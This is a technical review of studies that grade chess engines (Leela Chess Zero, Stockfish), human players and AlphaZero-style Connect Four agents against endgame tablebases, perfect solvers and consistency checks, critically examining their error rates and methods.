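The researchers describe the T60 networks as products of self-play and present their test as a measurement of what AlphaZero-style learning achieves. But Lc0's developers had been experimenting for years with tablebases in training. If they used tablebases to correct T60's training data, the networks had learned partly from the same kind of source that the researchers later used to grade them.

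*TB Rescoring* (2018), by Lc0 developer killrducky, explains the method that the project tried in a run called test30. Volunteers' computers generated self-play games as usual, without tablebases. The server then searched each game for captures or pawn moves that had led to a position with five or fewer pieces. When it found one, it replaced the recorded result of all positions up to that point with the tablebase result, and it repeated this at the next such position.

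Suppose Lc0 captures a piece and reaches a won ending with king and pawn against king, but then misplays it and draws. Ordinary self-play would train the value head to score the position after the capture, and those before it, as draws. The correction changes the label to a win. It directly affects only the value head's training. The policy still learns from the search, and benefits indirectly because better values improve that search.

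Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) describes how the project took an offshoot of a later run, test40, and trained it further on data corrected with seven-piece tablebases. This network won the 15th season of TCEC. In another run, test51, the developers tried using the tablebases' distances to teach the policy to finish endgames faster, but turned this off because it interfered with another training setting.

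It is less clear whether they corrected T60's data. *End of era* (crem, 2019), the post that announced the run, lists what was new compared with test40 and does not mention tablebases, but such a list would leave out anything test40 already did. In the same post, crem also warns that T60 would not be a "clean run" and that the developers would probably add improvements along the way. By April 2021, shortly before the end of the period from which the researchers picked their strong network, the project had a tool called the rescorer for processing training data. *Joking FTW, Seriously* (Leela Chess Zero, 2021) notes that the rescorer needs Syzygy tablebase files to run, although the post discusses it as a way to convert Lc0's data for training a different kind of network.

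None of this proves that the tested networks learned from corrected results. If they did, Lc0 probably makes fewer endgame mistakes than a network trained by pure self-play would, so the published error rates would understate those of AlphaZero's method. The failures would also be harder to excuse, because a value head that had learned from exact results would still have rated a drawn rook ending at 0.91.

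T60 also differed from AlphaZero in the training target for its value head, which, according to crem, combined the game's result with the search's average value after the move. If the search is wrong about a position, training passes some of that error back to the value head, even when the recorded result is correct.

The networks are also old. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, from 2022 the project moved from convolutional networks, the kind tested here, to transformers, the kind used in large language models. The page dates the start of a later run, T80, which had a redesigned policy head, to April 2022. The error rates therefore describe Lc0 as it was in 2021, and a current network could do much better or fail in different positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023) also used tablebases to compare Lc0 with its main rival, Stockfish.

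## Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero and human players compared in chess endgames

Stockfish relies more on search and less on its neural network than Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) does. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes Stockfish's network as having only four layers and a single output, a score for the position. This makes it fast. In a TCEC final in March 2021, Stockfish examined about 150 million positions per second and Lc0 about 140,000. Stockfish's search follows both sides' moves to a certain depth and drops any line that either player could avoid with a better earlier move. It also searches unpromising moves less deeply.

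In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared Stockfish 15.1 with Lc0 0.29 on 17 endgames. Four of these have three pieces, seven have four and six have five. Besides the kings, the five-piece endgames give White two non-pawn pieces and Black one pawn. The researchers tested 1% of the five-piece positions and all the positions they had generated for the smaller endgames, excluding lost positions, for a total of 18.4 million. They first had both programs choose moves without search, and counted mistakes as Haque and colleagues did.

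### Results without search

Across all the endgames combined, Lc0 made a mistake in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish made one in 1.47% and 1.67% respectively. The table shows the error rates for the four- and five-piece endgames, calculated from the published counts. B stands for a bishop and N for a knight.

| Endgame | Stockfish, wins | Lc0, wins | Stockfish, draws | Lc0, draws |
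|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkb | 0.11% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| KQkq | 1.93% | 1.57% | 0.69% | 0.52% |
| KQkr | 0.96% | 0.79% | 9.65% | 4.60% |
| KRkr | 1.63% | 0.23% | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| KPkp | 1.60% | 1.82% | 3.38% | 1.44% |
| KRkp | 3.56% | 1.17% | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| KQkp | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.47% | 0.94% |
| KQBkp | 0.40% | 1.14% | 0.09% | 0.62% |
| KQNkp | 0.62% | 1.04% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| KQRkp | 0.26% | 1.14% | 0.54% | 3.44% |
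| KRBkp | 0.92% | 1.29% | 1.35% | 1.16% |
| KRNkp | 1.49% | 1.78% | 1.77% | 2.19% |
| KBNkp | 4.34% | 3.36% | 7.50% | 3.55% |

Both programs do worst on drawn positions with queen against rook (KQkr), where Stockfish plays a losing move in nearly one position in ten and Lc0 in nearly one in twenty. Bishop and knight against pawn (KBNkp) is the worst five-piece endgame for both and accounts for 29% of all Stockfish's mistakes and 24% of Lc0's.

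Lc0's published overall error rate is lower than Stockfish's, 1.24% to 1.54%, but this lead is fragile. It comes entirely from two endgames, KRkp and KBNkp. Over the other 15, Stockfish makes slightly fewer mistakes, 143,042 to Lc0's 146,956. The lead also depends on pooling a 1% sample of the five-piece positions with much larger shares of the smaller endgames. If each position in that 1% sample counted a hundred times, to represent the positions left out, Stockfish's overall error rate would be 1.63% and Lc0's 1.68%.

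Lc0 has the lower error rate in 11 of the 14 four-piece columns (wins and draws counted separately), and Stockfish in 9 of the 12 five-piece columns. In the three-piece endgames, Stockfish misses 19 wins with king and queen against king, and Lc0 misses 173. With king and rook against king, Stockfish misses none and Lc0 misses 23. The other two three-piece endgames, with a lone bishop or knight, are always drawn, so no move can be a mistake.

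Sadmine and colleagues conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish and draws easier for Lc0. For Lc0, this is mostly an effect of pooling the endgames, because more than half of the drawn positions come from KQkq and KRkr, where it rarely errs on draws. Lc0 errs more often on draws than on wins in 7 of the 13 endgames in the table. Haque and colleagues' 2021 figures showed more frequent mistakes on whichever result is rarer, but that pattern also holds in only 7 of the 13.

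The researchers also measured the value each program assigned to its wrong moves in four-piece endgames, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The average was −408 where only Lc0 erred and 282 where only Stockfish erred. They take Lc0's larger figure as a sign that it judges its own bad positions more accurately. But this is weak evidence about either program, because the standard deviations are 1,739 and 1,476, and the paper doesn't explain why a measure of loss should have opposite signs in the two groups.

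### The last pawn

In eight of the endgames, Black has only a king and a pawn, and White has one or two stronger pieces. Human players seldom miss a chance to capture the pawn, since a bare king cannot win. Sadmine and colleagues therefore sorted White's won positions by whether the pawn was under attack.

In KQRkp, 87% of Stockfish's 2,388 mistakes came with the pawn under attack. But a queen and a rook attack many squares, and the pawn was also under attack in 57.5% of the positions that Stockfish played correctly. These shares imply that Stockfish erred in about 0.39% of the positions with an attacked pawn, roughly five times the 0.08% rate in the others.

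In six of the other seven endgames, Stockfish's mistakes involved an attacked pawn less often than its correct moves did, and in KBNkp the two shares were nearly equal. Lc0's mistakes involved an attacked pawn less often than its correct moves in all eight endgames. So an attacked pawn usually goes with an easier position, and the paper does not explain why KQRkp is an exception for Stockfish.

One possible cause is stalemate. When White captures the last pawn, Black has only the king left to move, and the game is drawn if the king has no legal move and is not in check. A queen and rook together can easily take away all the king's squares, so a program that tends to capture and doesn't test for stalemate would make this kind of mistake. However, queen and bishop should show some of the same effect, and it doesn't appear there.

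The paper also concludes that Lc0 makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when the last pawn is under attack. Such mistakes are a smaller share of Lc0's total than of Stockfish's, but Lc0 often makes more of them. In KQRkp, they account for only 51% of Lc0's 10,633 mistakes, or about 5,400, compared with about 2,100 for Stockfish. The same calculation gives Lc0 more such mistakes in five of the eight endgames.

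### Doubts about the comparison

The paper compares the "raw policies" of the two programs, but Stockfish has no policy network like Lc0's. Its network only scores positions, so Stockfish must at least score the position after each possible move before choosing one. Sadmine and colleagues don't describe how they did this. If they looked one move ahead, the closest equivalent in Lc0 would be to pick the move that leads to the position its value head rates highest. That test could give a different result, since Lc0's policy and value heads sometimes disagree.

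The strength setting is another problem. To make the programs equally strong, the researchers gave both an Elo rating of 2850, the highest Stockfish then offered. According to Stockfish's documentation, *UCI & Commands*, the Elo setting works only if the user also turns on UCI_LimitStrength, which is off by default. With that option on, Stockfish converts the rating into a "skill level", as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) records. At reduced skill levels, it sometimes plays a weaker move by design. A bug report in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) shows the same routine running at an Elo of 2900, though in a much later version.

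The paper doesn't mention the option. If it was on, some of Stockfish's mistakes may have been deliberate. If it was off, Stockfish played at full strength and the setting did nothing to match the two programs. Stockfish's perfect record in 21,959 won positions with king and rook against king is evidence against frequent random errors, but doesn't rule out occasional ones.

The paper also doesn't name Lc0's network, although the network matters more than the version of the program around it. This network was clearly weaker in these endgames than the strong network of the 2021 study. In KRkr, where the two test sets are of similar size, it erred in 0.34% of positions, compared with 0.01% in 2021. In king and queen against king, it made more mistakes than even the weak network of 2021. The Elo of 2850 may mean that the researchers picked a network with about that rating, some 200 points below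 the strong one. Because the networks differed in strength, the figures can't be used to measure how Lc0 improved between 2021 and 2023.

The two studies also count different numbers of positions for the same endgames.

| Endgame | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 2,228,251 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 2,677,696 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 939,984 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 569,812 |

The first two differences probably arise because Haque and colleagues kept only positions in which the legal moves lead to different results, while the later study dropped only lost positions. The later study's sets therefore include some positions where no mistake is possible, which makes them larger and lowers the error rate slightly.

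This cannot explain why the KPkp set shrank by a factor of eight. Part of the reason may be how the researchers removed equivalent positions. Sadmine and colleagues mention mirroring the board horizontally, vertically and diagonally. All three are valid without pawns, but pawns move in one direction, so a position with pawns is equivalent only to its left-right mirror image. If the researchers treated all eight orientations as equivalent, they would have kept about a quarter of the positions that should remain. That would explain a factor of four and leave a factor of about two unexplained. It also doesn't apply to KQkr, which has no pawns. Neither paper gives a reason.

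After the test without search, the researchers repeated four sets with a search of up to 400 nodes (positions examined): drawn KQkr, won KRkr, and both won and drawn KRkp. Both programs improved greatly and the gap narrowed, but Lc0 stayed ahead. The choice of sets favoured Lc0, because the researchers picked those where the programs had differed most, and Lc0 had led in all four. The equal node limit also severely handicapped Stockfish. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had the same version of Stockfish play at least 1,000 games against Lc0 and found that it needed about 81,000 nodes per move to match Lc0's 400.

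All these programs are several years old. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a later talk by the same research group (Haque, Husna and colleagues), reuses the 2021 Lc0 results for its chess part, so it adds no measurements of newer engines.

### Human moves graded by tablebase

The engine studies didn't test people, so they don't show whether missing one draw in twenty with queen against rook is good or bad by human standards. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) graded human moves with the same definition of a mistake in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They used about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. From these they took every position with six or fewer pieces in which the player to move was not already lost, which gave 24.6 million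 decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by the tournament players.

Their measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are mistakes, which they call the blunder potential and write as $\beta$. If 5 of 20 legal moves are mistakes, $\beta$ is 0.25, and a player who moved at random would err a quarter of the time. People do better than that, of course. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model describes how much better. Suppose a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given correct move as any given mistake. The chance of a mistake is then

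$$\gamma_c = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c \approx 100$ for the tournament players. In a position where half the moves are mistakes, the model predicts an error rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. Where nine moves in ten are mistakes, it predicts 38% and 8%.

Difficulty affected error rates more than skill did over the range of players in each dataset. A 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the amateurs' error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

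The analysis of time pressure used amateur games in which each player had three minutes in total. Error rates were fairly flat until the last ten seconds, then rose sharply. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left made fewer mistakes in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left made in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8. Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to get it wrong, presumably because players think longest when they don't know what to do.

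Anderson and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether an amateur would make a mistake. They used 600,000 decisions, half of them mistakes, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| All measures of difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

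The additional measures of difficulty describe the opponent's choices after each move. For example, a player might find a mistake harder to recognise if it leaves the opponent few ways to exploit it.

Skill still matters. The test mixes very easy positions with very dangerous ones, so difficulty can explain much of the variation in the results. Within each of 25 common positions, where difficulty was constant, predictions based on the player's rating alone were 62% correct, and those based on time were 54% correct. A small advantage on each move also adds up, and a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200.

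In a few common positions, higher-rated players even made more mistakes than lower-rated ones. In all of these examples, the player to move has a won position and cannot lose, so the stronger players had nothing to gain from giving up the win. The paper does not explain why they made more mistakes. Lc0 likewise does not always play better in a given position when it searches longer.

These results don't allow a direct comparison between people and engines. The human decisions come from positions that arose in games, while the engine studies used all legal positions or a sample of them, and most legal positions never arise in a game. The humans also played under time pressure. A fair test would give an engine the positions from the human games and use the same definition of a mistake. It would also be useful to sort the engines' mistakes by blunder potential, which can be calculated from the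 tablebases Haque and colleagues used. They sorted the mistakes by decision depth, which predicted the raw policy's mistakes poorly.

### A puzzle with a known solution

Most chess positions have too many pieces for any tablebase. In some of them, a forced checkmate still proves what the result should be, and anyone can verify it by going through the opponent's possible replies.

Maharaj and colleagues used a position of this kind, Plaskett's Puzzle, which Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. The original contains a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, though White still wins. Moving one black knight corrects the flaw and gives White a forced mate in 15 moves. The mate begins with the knight check Nf6 and soon requires White, already behind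 in material, to give up a knight.

Stockfish 14 found the mate in the corrected puzzle after 24 minutes on an ordinary laptop processor. At first it missed the winning move, probably because it searches moves that lose material less deeply. Lc0 examined 60 million nodes without finding the mate. The researchers estimate, based on the hardware used in TCEC, that this search gave Lc0 about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

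Lc0 went wrong by searching the winning check too little. Its policy gave a capture on e3 a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%, and the search then spent 92.5% of its nodes on the capture and only 7.4% on the check. The advantage of the check becomes visible only when the search reaches the mate. Until then, the value head evaluates the position as losing for the side giving check.

When the researchers played the first move for Lc0, it found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. In the original search, Lc0 had already spent about 4.4 million of its 60 million nodes (7.4%) on this move. At that rate, it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million nodes in total, so it may not have been far from the solution when the researchers stopped it. This estimate is rough because a search that starts one move later may develop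 differently.

The mate proves that White's winning chance after the winning move is 100%, not the roughly 5% that Lc0 estimated. To prove that Lc0's preferred move was a mistake, one would also have to show that it doesn't win. Stockfish's evaluations make this very likely, but they are estimates. A puzzle also can't provide an error rate, because composers look for positions that are hard to solve. *Impartial Games* (2022) also selects its chess positions, to show how positions that depend on parity can defeat Lc0.

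### Comparing evaluations that must agree

Fluri and colleagues developed a test that uses pairs of positions whose values must be equal. If a program evaluates the two positions differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. The test therefore needs neither a tablebase nor a known solution.

They used four kinds of position pair. The first rotates or reflects the board, which doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights. The second swaps the two sides' pieces and the player to move, which works in any position. The third compares the positions before and after a player's only legal move, which must have the same value once the sign is adjusted for the change of player. The fourth makes the same comparison for the program's recommended move, which should also preserve the value if it is correct.

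The researchers tested Lc0 0.29 with 400 simulations per position, using a network from the later T80 training run. For the rotations and reflections, they generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side and recorded the largest difference in evaluation among the eight versions of each. For the other checks, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. On Lc0's evaluation scale, a certain win and a draw differ by 1.

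| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large differences are rare but occur, including in positions from master games. Haque and colleagues left the question of mirror images open in 2021, but a later Lc0 network does not always treat them alike. The rates for rotations are not directly comparable with the others because random positions are unusual and comparing eight versions gives more chances to find a difference.

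How much a difference proves follows from simple arithmetic. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the evaluations of two positions with the same true value $V^*$, then

$$|v_1 - V^*| + |v_2 - V^*| \geq |v_1 - v_2|$$

If a program gives a position and its mirror image different values, at least one value must be wrong by half the difference or more. The test doesn't show which value is wrong or whether the program would choose a wrong move, because a poor evaluation may still rank the moves correctly. Equal values can also both be wrong. Lc0 gave a value of 0.91 to one of the drawn endings in the 2021 study, and that position would pass the test if Lc0 also gave its mirror image 0.91.

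More search makes Lc0 more consistent, but slowly. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes (three doublings) reduced failures of the recommended-move check by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference, or 1.4 to 1.9 per doubling. In the four-piece endgames, each doubling reduced the strong network's mistakes by a factor of about 2.8. The two figures measure different things in different positions, but search may well help more in endgames, where it can reach the end of the game.

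Random sampling may also miss the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for positions that Lc0 evaluated differently after a half turn of the board. The algorithm repeatedly alters and combines the positions with the largest differences. With 1,600 nodes per position, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the positions it examined, compared with 0.01% in the random sample. These rates depend on how extensively the algorithm searches, so they aren't estimates of how often Lc0 fails in normal play.

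Stockfish also failed the checks, and had more of the largest differences than Lc0, partly because of how it scores positions. It reports a certain win once its advantage is big enough, while Lc0 does so only when it has found a forced mate. The same change in a position can therefore produce a larger difference in Stockfish's evaluations.

Sometimes an inconsistency leads to an error that readers can check on the board. In a position from a master game, Lc0 estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now give mate.

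## Connect Four agents checked against a perfect solver

A solver can grade every move of a Connect Four game, whereas chess tablebases cover only positions with a few pieces. The agents researchers have tested this way are small and have no record of superhuman play.

### How the solver scores a move

These tests rely on Pons's solver, which scores a draw as 0. For other results, Pons describes the size of the score as the number of moves before the end of the game. "End" here means the point at which the board would be full, so the quickest wins get the highest scores.

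Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, give the exact rule. If a move completes four in a row when $m$ discs are already on the board, its score is

$$\frac{43 - m}{2}$$

rounded down. Any other move gets the opponent's best score in the position that follows, with the sign reversed. Each player has 21 discs, so the score is the number of discs the winner has left just before placing the winning one. A win with the fourth disc, the earliest possible, scores 18, and a win with the last disc scores 1. The centre column scores 1 on the empty board because a perfect opponent can hold out until the first player's last disc.

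*Improvements to Increase the Efficiency of the AlphaZero Algorithm* (Clausen, Reichhuber and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to test moves against these scores. The strong test accepts only the fastest win or the slowest loss, while the weak test accepts any move that leads to the same result as the best one, so only moves that fail the weak test are mistakes.

### Test sets by phase and difficulty

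AlphaZero.jl is an open-source version of AlphaZero written in the programming language Julia. Its tutorial, *Training a Connect Four Agent*, applies the weak test to Pons's sets of test positions. It sorts them by the number of discs on the board and the number of plies left if both sides play perfectly.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Beginning | at most 14 discs played |
| Middle | 15 to 28 discs played |
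| End | more than 28 discs played |
| Easy | fewer than 14 plies left |
| Medium | 14 to 28 plies left |
| Hard | more than 28 plies left |

Only six of the nine combinations are possible on a board with 42 cells. A position with more than 28 discs has fewer than 14 empty cells, so every "end" position is easy. A "middle" position can be easy or medium, and only a "beginning" position can be hard.

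"Easy" here means that the game would end soon under perfect play. A position early in the game is easy only if a player has already made a serious mistake, since perfect play from the empty board lasts 41 plies. A network may still misplay an easy position. In the chess endgames, Leela Chess Zero's raw policy often failed in rare kinds of positions close to mate.

The agent trained on a desktop computer with one graphics card. It played 5,000 games against itself in each of 15 iterations, with 600 simulations per move. Each iteration took one to two hours. Its network has about 1.6 million parameters, while AlphaGo Zero's has about 100 million, according to the tutorial.

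The tutorial plots the error rates on the solver's positions and reports that, with search, the agent makes few mistakes that a player could detect by planning up to 14 moves ahead. It still makes mistakes in the opening and in decisions whose consequences come later. Leela Chess Zero with search showed a similar pattern in queen against rook, where all its remaining mistakes were at high decision depths.

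The tutorial does not check the raw policy, meaning the network without search, against a solver. It reports games between the raw policy and two simple opponents, one of them a program that searches five plies ahead and evaluates positions with a handwritten formula. The network won no games at first but ended up significantly stronger than that program. The program takes any win and avoids any avoidable loss within five plies, so the network must have learned a good deal about tactics. But a player can beat such an opponent without knowing who would win with perfect play.

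### Networks trained on the solver's moves

Clausen and colleagues wanted to make AlphaZero's training more efficient and used Connect Four to measure progress. They first trained networks directly on the solver's answers, without self-play, to see how well such networks could do.

The researchers generated a million positions from games in which half the moves were random and half perfect. They then removed duplicates and trivial positions, and accepted only the strongest moves as correct. They used 800,000 of these positions for training and 100,000 for the final test. In a second version of the data, they took only one position from each game, which made the positions more varied.

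| Residual blocks | Parameters | Best move, first version | Best move, second version | Result, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.57 million | 91.63% | 92.44% | 79.23% |
| 10 | 3.05 million | 92.37% | 93.00% | 79.67% |
| 20 | 6.01 million | 92.68% | 93.49% | 79.93% |

Even the largest network missed the solver's choice in 6.5% of the test positions. It had learned from hundreds of thousands of correct answers, so misleading results from self-play can't explain these misses. Making the network almost four times as large raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. More training positions might have helped more, but Clausen and colleagues didn't vary the number of positions.

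The networks did much worse at predicting who would win than at choosing moves. One reason may be that a player can often find the right move without knowing the result, for example when there is only one way to stop an immediate threat. Another is that training gave errors in the predicted result one hundredth of the weight of errors in the move.

Clausen and colleagues then trained agents by self-play and measured how often the move chosen by search agreed with the solver. Accuracy rose during training, in plots whose accuracy axes end at 92%. So agents using self-play and search were about as accurate as the networks that had learned from the solver and used no search, or slightly less accurate. The comparison is rough because it is unclear from the paper whether both tests used the same positions. Half-random games also produce many positions that a good player would rarely reach.

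Clausen and colleagues tried to tune the search during self-play by treating different settings as players in a league. They gave the settings Elo ratings and made small random changes to the most successful ones. Over 1,000 matches, the settings that emerged won more games than the others but played worse according to the solver.

The paper doesn't explain how this happened. The evolved settings may have been better at exploiting other league players' mistakes. The strong test may also account for part of the difference, if these settings tended to win more slowly.

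They also tried replacing the separate self-play games with one large search tree. At first the search explored many different positions, but it soon settled on a few typical games, even when they massively increased the exploration constant.

### Sixty games with no perfect one

Kong and colleagues trained a standard AlphaZero agent in three separate runs and had the final networks play 60 games against themselves. They also tested positions reached by random legal moves. Their second agent learned partly from the solver. They count the opening move as ply 0.

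| Measure | Standard agent | Agent with solver labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in 60 games | 1,700 of 2,165 (78.5%) | 1,828 of 2,153 (84.9%) |
| Games without a miss | 0 | 0 |
| Average ply of first miss | 0.87 | 5.28 |
| Average longest run of matches | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Matches in random positions | 33 of 56 (58.9%) | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Neither agent played a perfect game, but their match rates make that unsurprising in a sample of sixty games. A game has about 36 plies. If each move matched the solver's with a probability of 78.5%, independently of the others, about one game in 6,000 would have no misses. At 84.9%, it would be about one in 360.

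A miss is also not necessarily a mistake, because Kong and colleagues use the strong test. They publish one full game in which the standard agent played both sides, always chose its preferred move, and missed eight times in 39 plies. The best available score in the table below follows from the opponent's previous move.

| Ply | Player | Best available score | Score of the move played | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
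| 0 | First | 1 | −1 | win becomes loss |
| 2 | First | −1 | −2 | loses sooner |
| 3 | Second | 2 | 1 | wins later |
| 8 | First | −1 | −3 | loses sooner |
| 9 | Second | 3 | 0 | win becomes draw |
| 10 | First | 0 | −2 | draw becomes loss |
| 13 | Second | 2 | 0 | win becomes draw |
| 21 | Second | 0 | −2 | draw becomes loss |

Three of the eight misses, at plies 2, 3 and 8, only change how long the game will last. The other five are mistakes. The match rate for this game is 79%, close to the average for all 60 games.

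Ignoring the three harmless misses makes the agent look better, but the match rate also overstates how well it plays, because in 13 of the 39 positions the player to move had already lost and could not make a mistake. The agent made mistakes in five of the other 26, or 19%. If five in eight of all 465 misses were mistakes, the rate over the 60 games would be similar, at about one in five of the 1,351 positions that were not already lost, but one game is a weak basis for this estimate. Kong and colleagues have the scores needed to calculate the exact rate but don't report it.

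Many matches also require no skill. In ten of the 39 positions, every legal move was among the best, either because all had the same score or because only one column was open. A player choosing columns at random would match the solver about 52% of the time in these 39 positions, so 78.5% is much less impressive than it sounds. The long runs of matches have a similar explanation. The longest run in this game was the last 17 plies, when at most four columns were open.

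### The opening move

The standard agent's first miss came at ply 0.87 on average, so it usually went wrong within the first two plies. A miss at ply 0 is always a real mistake, because only the centre column wins. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agent is "unable to discern the correct opening move."

The 60 first-miss plies must add up to 52 and, given the standard deviation of 1.31, their squares must add up to 148. Because plies are whole numbers, this is possible only if between 19 and 41 of them are zero, which means the agent missed the opening move in roughly a third to two thirds of the games. A player choosing at random would find the correct opening move in about one game in seven.

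Some of these misses may come from the randomness deliberately added to the agent's move choices during self-play training. Kong and colleagues don't say clearly whether the 60 graded games also used this randomness. The games must have varied somehow, because if each of the three networks had played the same game 20 times, the total number of moves would be a multiple of 20, and 2,165 is not. But randomness can't explain all the misses, because the agent also opened in a losing column in the published game, where it always played its preferred move.

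Kong and colleagues say that such an agent is strong, and present their results as a gap between superhuman and perfect play. They define superhuman play as performance better than strong practical baselines or human players, but they report no games against either. A small version of AlphaZero may be weak. The AlphaZero.jl tutorial says that, to its developers' knowledge, none of the many Python versions could learn on a single desktop computer to beat a program that looks two plies ahead.

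The agent also trained on only 14,000 games (20 iterations of 700), while the AlphaZero.jl agent played 75,000. More training might remove many of the misses. Kong and colleagues tested only the final network from each run, and they list the effect of the stopping point as an open question.

The published game offers some evidence of tactical skill. A short search could not have found the consequences of any of the five mistakes. With perfect play, the mistake at ply 21 let the opponent win 17 plies later, and the other four each gave up or allowed a win at least 26 plies away. This fits the AlphaZero.jl result, where the agent rarely made mistakes that it could have avoided by planning 14 moves ahead. The agent in the published game may well beat casual players, but the paper doesn't show that it is superhuman.

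### What 56 random positions can show

The standard agent matched the solver in 33 of 56 random positions. If these are a fair sample of the positions that random play produces, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's match rate is about 46% to 71%. This shows that the agent is far from perfect by the strong test, but the interval is too wide for a useful estimate of how far.

The interval for the agent with solver labels runs from about 64% to 86%, so the two intervals overlap. If the agents were equally good and the positions independent, a gap of at least ten matches would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Both agents probably faced the same positions, which would allow a more sensitive comparison, but that requires knowing which positions each agent missed.

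The choice of positions is also only one source of uncertainty. The standard agent's match rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across evaluation runs. With only three trained networks, another run could give a noticeably better or worse agent. The 2,165 moves from full games also come from only three networks, and moves within a game are not independent.

The lower match rate in random positions doesn't prove that the agent plays worse outside its usual games, because the full games include many late positions in which most or all legal moves match. Separating the two effects would require comparing positions with the same number of discs and the same number of best moves.

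### Training with the solver's answers

The second agent in the study shows how much correct answers help an agent that otherwise trains as usual. Kong and colleagues call the method AlphaZero Auxiliary Loss (AZAL). After each round of self-play, the program sends the new positions to the solver, which returns all the best moves for each. The network then trains on these moves in addition to its usual targets.

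For each position, the program turns the solver's answer into a list of probabilities. Every best move gets a weight of 1.001 and every other legal move gets 0.001, and the program divides these weights by their sum. With seven legal moves and one best move, the best move gets 99.4% and each of the others 0.1%. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

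where the last term penalises the policy for differing from the solver's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. The search doesn't consult the solver, and the value head still learns from the results of the agent's own games.

This means that the policy has two teachers, which may disagree. If $\pi$ is the share of visits that the search gives each move and $q$ is the solver's list, the policy that minimises the two penalties together is

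$$p = \frac{\pi + \lambda q}{1 + \lambda}$$

Suppose the search gives 70% of its visits to a wrong move and 30% to the only correct one. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy would learn to give the correct move a probability of about 65%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, that would fall to about 44%, and the wrong move would remain more likely. Search may then correct the policy or make it worse, depending on the value head, which is not trained on the solver's output.

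In the 60 games, the labels reduced misses per game from 7.8 to 5.4 and delayed the first miss by more than four plies on average. In the published example, the agent with labels opened in the centre and kept the win until ply 18, when it made a losing move. Each side then made one more mistake, and the second player won with the last disc on the board. All three misses were real mistakes. The game's match rate of 93% is well above this agent's average, so the example shows the agent playing better than it usually does.

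Kong and colleagues say in the full paper that the labels don't produce perfect play in Connect Four, but in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, they claim "near-perfect play." An average of more than five misses per game doesn't support that claim, even if some misses only affect the length of the game.

Solver labels may be able to achieve more than Kong and colleagues' result shows. Their agent received labels only for positions from its own games, and the study didn't test different values of $\lambda$ or different search budgets. Clausen and colleagues' networks learned only from the solver, on a much wider range of positions, and without search they matched it in more than 93% of their test positions.

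### Lost positions that the agent went on to win

Kong and colleagues also looked for cases in which self-play produces a misleading result. They counted how often the player to move won from a position that was lost for that player according to the solver. For the standard agent, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions (14.4%). In each case, the opponent must have made at least one later mistake.

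In training, results like these mislead the value head. Suppose the other 697 lost positions all ended in defeat. The average recorded result would then be

$$\frac{117 - 697}{814} \approx -0.71$$

although the true value of every one of these positions is −1. Any draws among them would move the average even closer to zero. A value head that reproduced these results perfectly would therefore be too optimistic about lost positions by at least 0.29 on average.

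However, a single game can contribute several of the 117 positions, so they are not all separate failures. In the standard agent's published game, the first player was in a losing position at plies 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 but still won, which gives five such positions. The count also comes from games played after training. The agent probably played worse earlier in its training, so the results it learned from may have been more misleading than the results of these later games.

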